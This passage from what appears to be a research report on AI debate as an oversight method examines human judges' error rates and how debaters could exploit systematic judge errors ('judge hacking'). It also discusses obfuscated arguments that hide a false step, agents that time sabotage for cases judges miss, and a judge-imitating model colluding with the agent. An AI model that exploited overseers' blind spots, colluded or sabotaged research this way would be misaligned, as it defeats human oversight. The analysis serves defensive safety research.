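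A later method, SPAR-H, has only two base error rates. The NRC worksheets give 0.1% for carrying out an action and 1% for a diagnosis, in which someone has to work out what is going on. Reading a ledger entry is closer to an action, while deciding whether a software library behaves as documented is closer to a diagnosis.

These rates look more precise than they are. The German reactor-safety organisation GRS considers the THERP data insufficiently validated and notes that they rely on expert judgement. SPAR-H's base rates were calibrated against older methods, so agreement between the methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

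### Checking a calculation

Working alone, Panko's students found 63% of the errors in a whole spreadsheet without knowing how many it contained. Someone checking a single formula doesn't have to search, so the 37% miss rate is probably much too high for a leaf claim about one calculation.

It's more informative about judging without an opponent. A judge who had to find the false entry in the ledger alone would face the same kind of task as the students, but with a much longer document.

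### Deciding whether one sentence follows from another

Bowman and colleagues gave online workers captions of photographs and asked them to write new sentences that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the caption. For about 57,000 of the caption-sentence pairs, four more people then each chose one of the same three labels.

An individual label matched the majority 89% of the time, and all five people agreed on 58% of the pairs. When they disagreed, it was usually four against one. This suggests that many of the disagreements were random errors, which a majority vote would remove.

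Some of the workers' disagreements came from ambiguity. If one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other a boat sinking in the Atlantic, they contradict each other only if they are about the same boat, so workers can read both carefully and still disagree. A leaf claim that isn't self-contained would cause the same problem, and a vote would only show which reading was more popular.

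The captions described everyday scenes. With harder material, even published labels can be wrong. The 6.7% in the table covers the wrong labels that Seo and colleagues found in fact-checking collections and excludes ambiguous examples.

### Experts checking one step at a time

*FindTheFlaws* comes closer to the harder leaf claims. Recchia and colleagues took 113 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write one argument for each answer, which gave 452 arguments with 4,843 sentences in total. Two experts (three in law) reviewed every sentence and flagged those that were illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong.

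The experts agreed on 84% of the sentences about Lojban and 80% of those about surgery and law, though in law two votes out of three were enough to call a sentence flawed. The researchers left out the sentences on which the experts disagreed, and compared the verdicts on the rest with those of other experts. The error rates in the table therefore cover only the clearer sentences, on which there was an agreed answer.

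In law and Lojban, the experts were much more likely to accept a flawed sentence than to reject a sound one. The task may have encouraged this, because reviewers were looking for problems to write down. If their attention slipped, they would usually write nothing and the sentence would pass. A leaf judge who has to answer "true" or "false" might make the two kinds of error in different proportions.

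Experts also rejected sentences for different reasons. The lawyers caught 82% of the flawed sentences, but their explanations matched the original reviewers' for only 59%. An AI model compared the explanations, so the 59% is approximate. A debate judge who rejects a false claim for the wrong reason still reaches the right result, but may have been lucky and may do worse on the next claim.

Programmers did better at deciding whether a short program solved a problem. They had to support each verdict with test inputs, either four that the program handled correctly or one that it got wrong. A second programmer's verdict matched the first's 98% of the time, after the researchers removed questionable cases. When the programmers judged a written explanation of whether the program worked, agreement fell to 92%.

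The two programmers had particular trouble with explanations that reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. In most of these cases, only one of them noticed a flaw, and they described the same flaw 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find when the answer is wrong. A leaf judge who sees only the claim could have an advantage, because the judge doesn't know which conclusion it supports.

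It can also be unclear which step is the wrong one. An AI model compared flawed solutions to questions in mathematics, science and finance with correct ones, and named the first error in each. It picked the same step as the people who had prepared the solutions in 93% of cases, but in only 74% for a set of graduate-level science questions. Readers may disagree about whether a misleading but true statement counts as the first error. PRM800K contains 800,000 human verdicts on single steps in mathematical solutions, but OpenAI collected them to train models rather than to measure how often people are wrong.

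The medical questions produced by far the worst results. The researchers chose them so that GPT-4 got 80% wrong according to the answer key. Two clinicians with internet access reviewed each of its answers, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. The researchers kept the questions on which at least one of the two agreed with the key. Another clinician then judged the answers and accepted 56% of the wrong ones. The answers each discussed five options, so they were much longer than most leaf claims. But the result shows that professional training and half an hour of research don't guarantee a reliable verdict.

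### Time, load and expertise

The pilots' error rate depended heavily on how much they had to remember. They listened to instructions from air traffic control and repeated them at the end of the transmission:

| Items in the message | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 11 | 11% |
| 15 | 23% |
| 17 | 32% |
| More than 20 | More than 50% |

Longer messages give people more chances to slip, but that explains only part of the increase. If each rate is the share of messages with at least one mistake, and mistakes are independent, pilots got about 0.7% of items wrong in 5-item messages and 1.7% in 15-item messages. A leaf claim with many dates, exceptions and definitions could become harder to judge in the same way, although a judge who can reread it has less to remember.

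Interruptions also make people lose their place. In another experiment from the NRC's collection, trained people carried out a memorised sequence of steps on a computer. They lost their place 2% of the time without an interruption, 4% after a three-second interruption and 14% after a 22-second one. Their rate of other mistakes stayed at 2%. Distraction also slows people down. In a test where 169 people compared and confirmed numbers for a Bluetooth connection, the average time rose from 35 seconds to 88 when a red visual distraction was present.

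SPAR-H turns such influences into multipliers. These are some of the values for a diagnosis, which has a base rate of 1%:

| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Barely enough time | 10 |
| Extra time | 0.1 |
| High stress | 2 |
| Moderately complex problem | 2 |
| Highly complex problem | 5 |
| Obvious diagnosis | 0.1 |
| Little experience or training | 10 |
| Much experience or training | 0.5 |
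| Reduced fitness for work | 5 |
| Missing or misleading display | 50 |

An experienced person making an obvious diagnosis would fail 0.05% of the time (1% × 0.5 × 0.1). An inexperienced person with a moderately complex problem would fail 20% of the time (1% × 10 × 2). If that person is also unfit for work because of tiredness, multiplying by another 5 gives 100%, which is too high. With three or more harmful conditions, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. For a base rate *b* and a combined multiplier *M*, the error rate is

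*bM* / (*b*(*M* − 1) + 1).

With *b* = 0.01 and *M* = 100, this is about 50%. These multipliers don't come from leaf claims, so the exact results mean little. But the same person could plausibly be very reliable on one leaf claim and close to guessing on another.

The worksheets also assume that several checkers may tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each of four people would miss a certain error 1% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all four would miss it once in 100 million cases. Under SPAR-H, a second checker only slightly influenced by the same circumstances has a 6% chance of repeating the first one's mistake. The method requires at least "moderate" dependence for a third failure in a row, which gives a 15% chance of another miss, and "high" dependence for a fourth, which gives about 50%. All four would then miss the error about once in 22,000 cases.

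In Panko's study, too, some errors were probably hard for everyone. Students working in groups of three found 83% of the spreadsheet errors, but three people who each miss 37% independently would together find about 95%.

Expertise probably helps a great deal. Experts in *FindTheFlaws* were right about 90% of the time, compared with about 73% for freelancers in the same fields in the later experiment by Recchia's team. This direct comparison is weak, though, because the experts judged only single sentences that had an agreed answer.

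A critic who points out flaws can make up for some of a judge's missing expertise. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In a debate, the opposing debater fills this role, as long as the judge can read the objection along with the leaf claim.

### When errors are rare

In most of these studies, the errors people had to find were common. People do worse when what they are looking for is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

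This could matter for debate because training is supposed to make lying a losing strategy. If the training works, nearly every claim that reaches the judge will be true, and the judge may come to expect that.

A judge's overall accuracy can rise even as the judge misses a larger share of false claims. Suppose a judge misses false claims at the rates Wolfe's team found and never rejects a true one. If 500 of 1,000 leaf claims are false, the judge misses 7% of them, or 35, and is 96.5% accurate overall. If only 10 are false, the judge misses 30% of them, or 3, and accuracy rises to 99.7%. Lying therefore becomes more rewarding for a debater as it becomes rarer, so training might reduce it only up to a point.

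Searching a cluttered image is different from judging one sentence, and psychologists disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared. That suggests people were pressing the "no target" button out of habit. Wolfe and colleagues reported the same year that the effect persisted in images resembling X-rayed luggage, even when people could correct themselves. They also found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped.

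*FindTheFlaws* has a little evidence from a task closer to judging claims. After 149 medical questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the AI system was right only 20% of the time. One clinician, who reviewed all 319 answers, then agreed with the system less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, who split the same questions among them, showed no change. The first clinician could also have improved from practice on the first 149 questions.

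The debate experiments don't test the effect of rare lies, since one of the two answers was always wrong. How often judges see false claims may also depend on how a developer presents the leaf claims. False claims may be rare when the judge has to accept or reject a single claim, whereas one statement is always false when the judge sees the two debaters' conflicting statements in random order. Developers could also plant false claims among the real ones to keep judges alert and measure how many they miss, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans.

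### When many small checks beat one large one

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put effort, mental load and expertise into a single formula. In their setting, a person questions one AI system without an opponent and accepts its claim only after enough checks have succeeded. The probability that the person carries out a check correctly is

*c* = *f*(effort, expertise) × exp(−load / *r*(expertise)).

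The load is the amount of material the person must read and remember. The function *f* lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as effort or expertise increases. The scale *r* never falls as expertise increases either, so the same load harms an expert's judgment no more than a beginner's, and usually less.

The person has a fixed amount of effort to spend. Splitting a large check into small ones reduces the load of each, but it also leaves less effort for each and gives a true claim more chances to fail. To make it more likely that every check goes right, the small checks must have a total load below that of the large one by more than

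*r* × log(*f* for the large check / product of *f* for the small checks).

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, known as matrices. The person can multiply them again in full, or use a quick test with randomly chosen numbers that exposes a wrong result at least half the time. The aim is to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time:

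| | One full multiplication | Five quick tests |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per check | 120 | 24 |
| Load per check | 0.20 | At most 0.014 |
| Chance of doing each check correctly | 93.8% | About 99.1% |
| Highest chance of accepting a false claim | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| Lowest chance of accepting a true claim | 93.8% | 91.1% |

The five quick tests meet both targets, while the full multiplication narrowly misses the first. But to meet both targets, each quick test must be easy enough for a person to do correctly about 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the full multiplication.

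The result also depends on the chosen load. If the full multiplication has a load of 0.10 instead of 0.20, a false claim is accepted at most 3.4% of the time and a true one at least 96.6% of the time, so there is no longer a reason to split the multiplication.

Small checks also work badly if each covers too little. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference timetable with 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. If a person checks requirements at random and does each check correctly 90% of the time, they need more than 300 successful checks to meet the 5% target. An opponent who knew about a clash could point them straight to it.

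Debate still has some of the drawbacks of splitting. If a mistake in any of the eleven checks in the ledger example could change the outcome, and the judge gets each check wrong 0.1% of the time, the result is unreliable in about 1% of debates. With a 1% error rate per check, it is unreliable in about 10%.

Zhang and colleagues assumed the loads, the effort values and the shape of the formula rather than measuring them, and their simulations used AI models on both sides. They propose an experiment in which people review the same claims with the same total budget, either in one large check or in several small ones. They also warn that an average success rate wouldn't justify their guarantees, which require people to be reliable whatever the AI system writes, including accurate answers that it has made hard to check. The error rates from nuclear plants, captions and legal arguments are all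 averages.

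## How accurate must the judge be when debaters choose the claim?

A judge's average error rate measures how often the judge goes wrong on claims picked at random, but in a debate, two opponents who both want to win pick the claim. How much this matters depends on whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. Random errors vary unpredictably from one judgment to the next, while a systematic error recurs every time the judge sees the same kind of claim. If 1% of a judge's verdicts are random errors, a dishonest debater will lose almost every debate, but if that 1% is systematic, the debater may win every debate by steering it toward claims the judge gets wrong.

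### Random errors

Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of misreading any ledger entry, and a calculator checks the additions. One debater overstates the total, and the opponent traces the error to entry 700. The judge accepts the false figure 1% of the time, so the dishonest debater wins 1% of debates. The rate is the same for a ledger of a million entries, because that debate also ends at a single entry.

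The same judge would do much worse by reading the whole ledger. The chance of reading all 1,024 entries correctly is 0.99 to the power of 1,024, or about 1 in 30,000.

Honesty also remains the better strategy. If the leaf error rate is *e*, the honest side wins a share 1 − *e* of debates and the dishonest side wins *e*, a gap of 1 − 2*e*. The gap is positive as long as the judge does better than a coin toss. A smaller gap mainly means that training needs more debates before the advantage of honesty stands out from chance. The last column shows how many debates it takes for the honest side's expected lead to reach twice its typical random variation:

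| Leaf error rate | Honest side's advantage | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 points | 1 |
| 10% | 80 points | 3 |
| 30% | 40 points | 21 |
| 45% | 10 points | About 400 |
| 49% | 2 points | About 10,000 |

This is why Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out over the course of training". But someone who uses one debate to decide whether to trust one answer still faces the full 1% risk.

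### Systematic errors

Now suppose the judge misreads only ten of the 1,024 entries, because a badly printed 1 in each looks like a 7. That is again about 1%. One of the ten is entry 212, which is £170 but which every judge reads as £770.

A debater who knows this announces a total of £519,000, which is £600 too high, and puts the whole error on entry 212. The opponent finds the false half in every round and arrives at entry 212. The judge looks it up, sees £770 and rules for the liar. The opponent had no better move, because all the other entries match what the liar said.

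Telling the truth doesn't help either. If the debater announces the correct total, a dishonest opponent can steer the dispute to entry 212 and deny that it is £170, and the judge will agree with the opponent.

| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wins for a liar who picks an entry blindly | 1% | 1% |
| Wins for a liar who picks the best entry | 1% | 100% |

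When debaters choose the claim, the size of the tree matters a great deal, because a debater needs only one leaf claim that the judge systematically gets wrong. If one leaf claim in 1,000 is like this, a tree with 1,024 leaf claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one. At one in 10,000, the chance falls to 10%, but a tree with a million leaf claims would contain about 100 of them.

A debater can exploit a judge's errors even when they are only partly predictable. Suppose a judge has a 0.5% chance of error on each of 990 claims and a 60% chance on each of ten others. The average error rate is only 1.1%, but a debater who can always steer the debate to one of those ten claims wins 60% of debates by lying. The judge therefore has to be right more than half the time on the worst kind of claim a debater can reach, and a good average doesn't guarantee this. For the same reason, Zhang and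 colleagues don't base their guarantees on average success rates.

The debater also doesn't need to know in advance where the judge is weak. Suppose the debater lies about a random entry in each of 10,000 training debates. About 100 lies succeed whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. If the errors are random, the successful lies are scattered over the ledger, and a debater who repeats one will lose 99% of the time. If the errors are systematic, the successful lies are all on the same ten entries and work every time they are repeated, so training rewards the debater for going back to those entries.

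Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking, a term from theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### What more judges can fix

A developer could show each leaf claim to several people and go with the majority. If five judges each err 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least three of them are wrong about 0.9% of the time:

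| Each judge's error rate | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 9 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |

The bottom row applies to claims that mislead most people. Adding judges makes the verdict on these claims worse, because a larger group is more likely to reflect what most people think. If all five judges share a misconception, as when everyone who looks at entry 212 sees £770, taking a vote doesn't correct it.

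Most groups probably have both kinds of error. Suppose each of five judges is wrong on 10% of claims, including 2% on which all five are always wrong. If their other mistakes are independent, a majority vote reduces the average error rate from 10% to about 2.5%. Adding judges cannot bring it below 2%, and a dishonest debater who can steer the debate to a claim that all the judges get wrong still wins every time.

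Having several people judge the same claims can at least show whether independent or systematic errors are more common. Suppose ten people each judge the same 1,000 claims, we know the right answers, and 5% of the verdicts are wrong. If the errors are independent, about 400 claims will have at least one wrong verdict, but probably none will have more than four. If the errors are completely systematic, all ten people will get the same 50 claims wrong and no others.

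The debate experiments fall somewhere in between. If five judges each erred independently at the 12% rate from Khan's study, their majority would be wrong 1.4% of the time. The combined verdicts in that study were wrong 2% to 5% of the time, so the judges probably shared some mistakes.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, simple majority votes were right 62.5% of the time after a debate, barely more often than individual judges (61.3%). The published percentages fit 72 groups of about three people. If three judges with that individual accuracy had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 67% of the time. With so few groups, the difference could be chance. Larger panels of AI judges didn't do significantly better than smaller ones.

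More varied judges might share fewer misconceptions. Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could make judge hacking harder. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists several open research questions, including whether it helps to pool raters' answers, give more weight to confident ones, let raters talk to each other or give them more time. Confidence may not reveal systematic errors, since someone who mistakenly but clearly sees a 7 has no reason to hesitate.

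### Evidence that fails together

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe, and people combine the results into an overall safety assessment. They assume the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the work.

Their example is a set of ten papers, each with some evidence that the next system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. Together they make the risk look low, but all ten may rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the papers are independent, all ten are wrong about once in ten million cases. If they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they are all wrong if it is false, the chance that all ten are wrong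 is at least 10%.

Papers can be wrong together because the agents that wrote them have the same training, their reviewers have the same biases, or the research uses the same methods. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal this, since errors across a group of papers can be dependent even when the errors in any two are independent. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

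Training on human approval adds to the problem because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of an AI agent's mistakes may also be unlike any a person would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to check for it.

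Even a judge who gets every leaf right can't fully solve this problem, because debate usually relies on deductive arguments, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine them. An opponent could object that the ten papers share an assumption, but someone would still have to judge how much that weakens their evidence.

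That judgment may be too hard for one person. Bowkis and colleagues criticise existing protocols for assuming that a single person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly, when experts often disagree about what an experiment implies. Splitting the task is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider how often this is true in safety research an open question. They recommend choosing and training judges carefully and using structured group methods, but expect these to be insufficient on their own.

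### Letting the opponent overturn some answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving tried to design debate rules that tolerate systematic human errors. Debate is meant to shorten a full computation in which a person judges every leaf of the argument tree. In a separate comment, Irving split the safety of debate into two questions, whether every slightly altered version of that computation is safe and whether debate training produces one of those versions. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, so better debater training wouldn't be enough to fix it.

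Irving assumes that the human judgment oracle *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The questions are drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each one comes up. If developers know where some errors are, they can hopefully deal with those in other ways.

In this debate, one debater defends a claim and the opponent tries to refute it. The opponent also chooses a rule that marks certain questions, which may make up at most an ε-fraction of μ. If the debate reaches a marked question, the opponent can replace the judge's answer with any other.

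If ε is 1% and μ is spread evenly over the ledger, the opponent can mark ten entries, which is enough to stop the lie about entry 212. The opponent marks the ten badly printed entries, and when the judge reads £770, the opponent changes the answer to £170 and wins.

The opponent can use the same power against a true claim. Suppose the debater honestly says the total is £518,400. The opponent marks entry 700, steers the debate to it and changes £240 to £1,240. The debater loses, and would also lose with any other exact total, because changing one entry changes the sum.

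A debater can defend a less precise claim, such as that the total is more than £500,000. Suppose everyone knows that no entry is negative or above £1,500, so the ten marked entries are worth at most £15,000 together. The debater can count them all as zero and still reach at least £503,400. In each round, the debater gives a minimum for each half instead of an exact figure. These minimums remain true whatever permitted amounts the opponent writes into the marked entries.

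Irving shows that when debaters have unlimited computing power, the defending side can win if and only if some argument for the claim is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. Losing therefore doesn't show that a claim is false. For example, the exact total was true, but no argument for it could still hold after ten entries were changed.

The opponent's rule could be far too long to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving's solution, borrowed from cross-examination, is for the developer to save a copy of the opponent before the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the developer asks this copy whether to mark it, then resets the copy so that it can't adapt its answers to the debate. To check that the copy doesn't mark too many questions, the developer tests it on questions drawn from μ. In a sample of 1,000, a copy that marks 1% of questions would mark about ten, and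 one that marks 3% would mark about thirty, so cheating on this scale would be easy to notice.

The saved copy may have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving considered building up its choices gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but different branches can lead to the same question, so the allowance is hard to divide between them. It is also less clear what happens with realistic debaters, who can only use marking rules simple enough to compute.

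### Ordinary questions and debate questions

Irving says the protocol is misleading until someone specifies what μ is. μ could be the distribution of questions that people normally face or the distribution of leaf questions that trained debaters produce, and the two can be very different.

Suppose people normally face a million equally common questions and get 1,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. If training teaches debaters to steer every dispute to one of those 1,000, the judge is wrong every time. An opponent allowed to mark 0.1% of ordinary questions can mark all 1,000 and overturn every mistake, but can correct very few if the limit is 0.1% of the questions that come up in debates.

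A developer can always learn which questions trained debaters produce by watching them debate, but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. With either choice of μ, it is still an assumption that people are wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions.

Wei Dai had raised a similar concern in the comments on a forum version of UK AISI's safety case: training might lead debaters to ask people questions unlike any those people had considered. People might then answer in confusion, need a long time for philosophical reflection, or fall for an input that works on them like a jailbreak on an AI model. One of the safety case's authors suggested keeping the questions asked during deployment similar to those in training, and continuing to train throughout deployment. Wei Dai replied that the problem could arise during training itself.

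Irving broadly agreed with the concern and hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from questions people can judge. His model was Newtonian physics, because physicists knew the speeds and scales at which they had tested it long before they had a better theory. Debaters might likewise be able to show that a question lies outside the range where human judgment is reliable, even if people can't follow the right answer. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could draw such a boundary in philosophy. Irving accepted that the protocol won't be competitive with less cautious methods if the most important questions all lie outside the boundary.

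### Wei Dai's objections to the protocol

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could check, but for many of the questions we would want to ask, nobody has a reliable answer to compare people's answers with.

Irving suggested two approaches. When more resources lead to better answers, a developer can compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. This gives some idea of ε, provided the developer also knows μ, "which is hard". Otherwise, a developer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing".

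Comparing judges with better-resourced teams would miss any error that both make. This could be a serious problem in fields where even experts accept many wrong answers, as the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* did. Raising ε as far as is practical makes the protocol more cautious, but it doesn't show that people's actual error rate is below ε.

Wei Dai also objected that the opponent might be able to overturn every answer that matters. The analogy replaces the person with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. If μ covers all programs equally, the answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of them, so the opponent can overturn them all. The debater can then win only by proving the answer without the oracle.

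The same thing can happen with ledgers. Suppose a company has 1,000 ledgers of 1,024 entries each, and μ covers all of them equally. One per cent of all entries is 10,240, ten times as many as the disputed ledger contains. So the opponent can mark every entry in that ledger, which makes even the claim that its total is more than £500,000 impossible to defend.

The objection depends on the opponent choosing what to mark after seeing the question, and Wei Dai asked whether the opponent does. That seems to be true in the version with a saved copy, because the debate starts with the question and the developer saves the copy afterwards. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε and didn't answer this objection. Measuring the allowance against the disputed ledger alone would bring it back to ten entries, but people's error rate on that ledger could be much higher than their average.

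Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single number was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired or rushed, and many of these mistakes are close to random. Manipulation produces mistakes in the direction a dishonest debater wants.

### What the safety case requires

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In their plan, an AI model that imitates human judges decides most debates, so the assumption of "good human input" has two parts. People's systematic error relative to reality and the model's systematic error relative to people must each stay within some limit.

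Buhl and colleagues suggest that trial debates could support the claim about people. In mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, researchers could compare judges' verdicts with the truth. Elsewhere, they could at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show known biases. The sketch lists several ways this evidence could fail. Judges who do well in mathematics may do badly elsewhere, they may have biases nobody has thought to test, and nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable.

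Their main worry about the imitation is that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. The model doesn't need superhuman abilities, so they hope tests could show that it isn't capable of this.

The sketch leaves out questions of value, partly because people may be less biased about technical research. It also allows for some wrong answers. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and at most 0.5% are bad, which is at most 50 bad actions. If sabotaging the research takes 200, the agent will almost certainly fail, but if 20 are enough, the error rate is too high. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the remaining errors, because an agent that wants to cause harm could save its bad actions for cases the judges get wrong.

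As a further safeguard, the company would debate the agent's final research paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. If each of five debates has an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, the paper will pass all five once in 100,000 cases. But if the paper relies on a mistake that human judges always miss, five debates may be no more likely to catch it than one.

A commenter on the UK AISI forum version argued that good human input might not be enough, because it is unclear whether a huge tree of judgments leads to the truth even if people judge each claim sensibly. Another found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would explain difficult truths to the judge rather than end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war".

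No experiment has tested the assumption in full. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to find out how accurate people are in checkable fields and where systematic errors are most common. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list finding protocols that reduce the effect of systematic errors as an open problem.

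Liu and colleagues showed that rewriting an argument can move verdicts in a chosen direction, and Recchia and colleagues found that research without an opponent can strengthen people's belief in wrong answers. Both results show that systematic errors exist, but neither limits how common they could be among leaf claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* addresses the narrower question of whether debate helps a weaker judge rate a stronger model's answers more accurately.

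A full test would need debaters trained against human judges, because untrained debaters may not find the judges' weak spots. Several people would judge each leaf claim so that researchers could separate shared mistakes from random ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than one leaf claim in 1,000 produces a systematic error, researchers would need to test about 3,000 claims with known answers and find no such errors. They would have to repeat the test after further training, since the debaters might by then be choosing different claims.

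## Can an argument survive a few wrong leaf judgments?

If a conclusion depends on every leaf, as the total of a ledger does, one wrong judgment can overturn it. Other conclusions would stay the same even if several leaves changed. An argument that depends on every leaf can also cause a debate to fail even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### One false step that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano build an obfuscated argument out of plain logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a statement A that both sides think has an even chance of being true, then makes two subclaims, that A is true and that if A is true, so is F.

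In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So when F is false, exactly one of the two subclaims, A or "if A, then F", is false, and neither debater knows which.

The debater defends each subclaim in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that also have an even chance of being true. This gives four subclaims:

1. If B, then A.
2. If subclaim 1 is true, then A.
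3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If subclaim 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

Again exactly one is false, and each has a one in four chance of being the false one:

| Is A true? | B or C | False subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | 1 |
| No | B is false | 2 |
| Yes | C is true | 3 |
| Yes | C is false | 4 |

After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 leaves and one of them is false. The opponent can only guess which half contains it at each round, so they will reach the false leaf on average once in 1,024 debates. The ledger also had 1,024 entries, but the opponent could add up each half and see which total was wrong.

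A sound argument of the same size looks almost the same to the judge. All its leaves are true, but a dishonest opponent claims that one is false and says it can't tell which. Even a perfect judge would have to see hundreds of leaves to tell the two arguments apart. A judge who gets 1% of leaves wrong at random would call the leaf false in 1.0% of debates about the sound argument and 1.1% of debates about the flawed one.

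The physics team found that people can do this in ordinary language too. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to make the rest easy. As far as the team could tell, debaters could do this for every physics question the team had studied.

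A reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the argument is of this type. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work. A physicist may distrust an argument only because their experience solving many problems makes them feel that the approach will get messy, and a lay judge can't check that feeling. The argument about secret prime factors is easier to discredit, because the honest debater can explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little.

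### Small doubts at the leaves

When nobody can point to the false leaf, the debaters can only disagree about probabilities. Suppose an honest argument has thirty independent steps that must all be true. An opponent who gives each step a 96% chance of being true implies that the whole argument has only a 29% chance, while disputing each step by at most four percentage points.

That is about as wide as the disagreements got in the partial physics trees, where the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

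The reason lies partly in how the team scored probabilities. It scored debaters by how strongly the outcome favours one estimate over the other, because a rule that the closer estimate wins would reward exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Under the closer-estimate rule, a debater who says 99.99% would beat one who honestly says 98% in 98% of debates. On a logarithmic scale, the exaggerator gains 0.03 bits when the claim is true and loses 7.6 bits when it is false, so the honest debater does better by about 0.12 bits on average.

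The same rule makes small differences between estimates hard to judge. If the honest debater gives a leaf a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 96%, the judge should prefer the honest estimate only if the judge is more than 98.9% sure that the leaf is true, so a judge who is only "fairly certain" should prefer the dishonest one.

Separate probabilities can also hide what a debater knows. In the first step of the logical argument, the honest debater would give A and "if A, then F" a 50% chance each. Multiplying them gives F a 25% chance, although the debater knows that F is false. The team solved this by having the debater state the second probability assuming A is true, which makes that probability 0%.

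### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate starts. The team replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that limit in their 2023 paper. Their protocol is called doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation and the judge needs far less.

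If a debater can write out every step, an opponent with similar resources can read them all and find the flaw. The trick with the secret prime factors no longer works, because the debater would have to list far more possible factors than anyone could write down.

The paper also allows for people whose answers to the same question vary. As in the review of caffeine studies, the debater states the probability that a person would say yes, and real people answer only if the opponent objects. To continue the argument, the two debaters generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to turn the probability into a yes or a no.

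The number of answers needed depends on *K*, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's answers, and not on the argument's length. If everyone's probability of saying yes changes by at most one percentage point, the conclusion's probability may change by at most *K* points. An argument that rests on one human judgment has a *K* of 1. If 100 independent judgments must all be yes and each is nearly certain, *K* is about 100. A one-point drop in each lowers the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37%, and smaller drops have an even larger effect relative to their size.

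The number of human answers needed grows with the square of *K*, so the argument with 100 judgments needs 10,000 times as many as the argument with one. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to the disputed question to check the stated probability to within a sixth of a percentage point.

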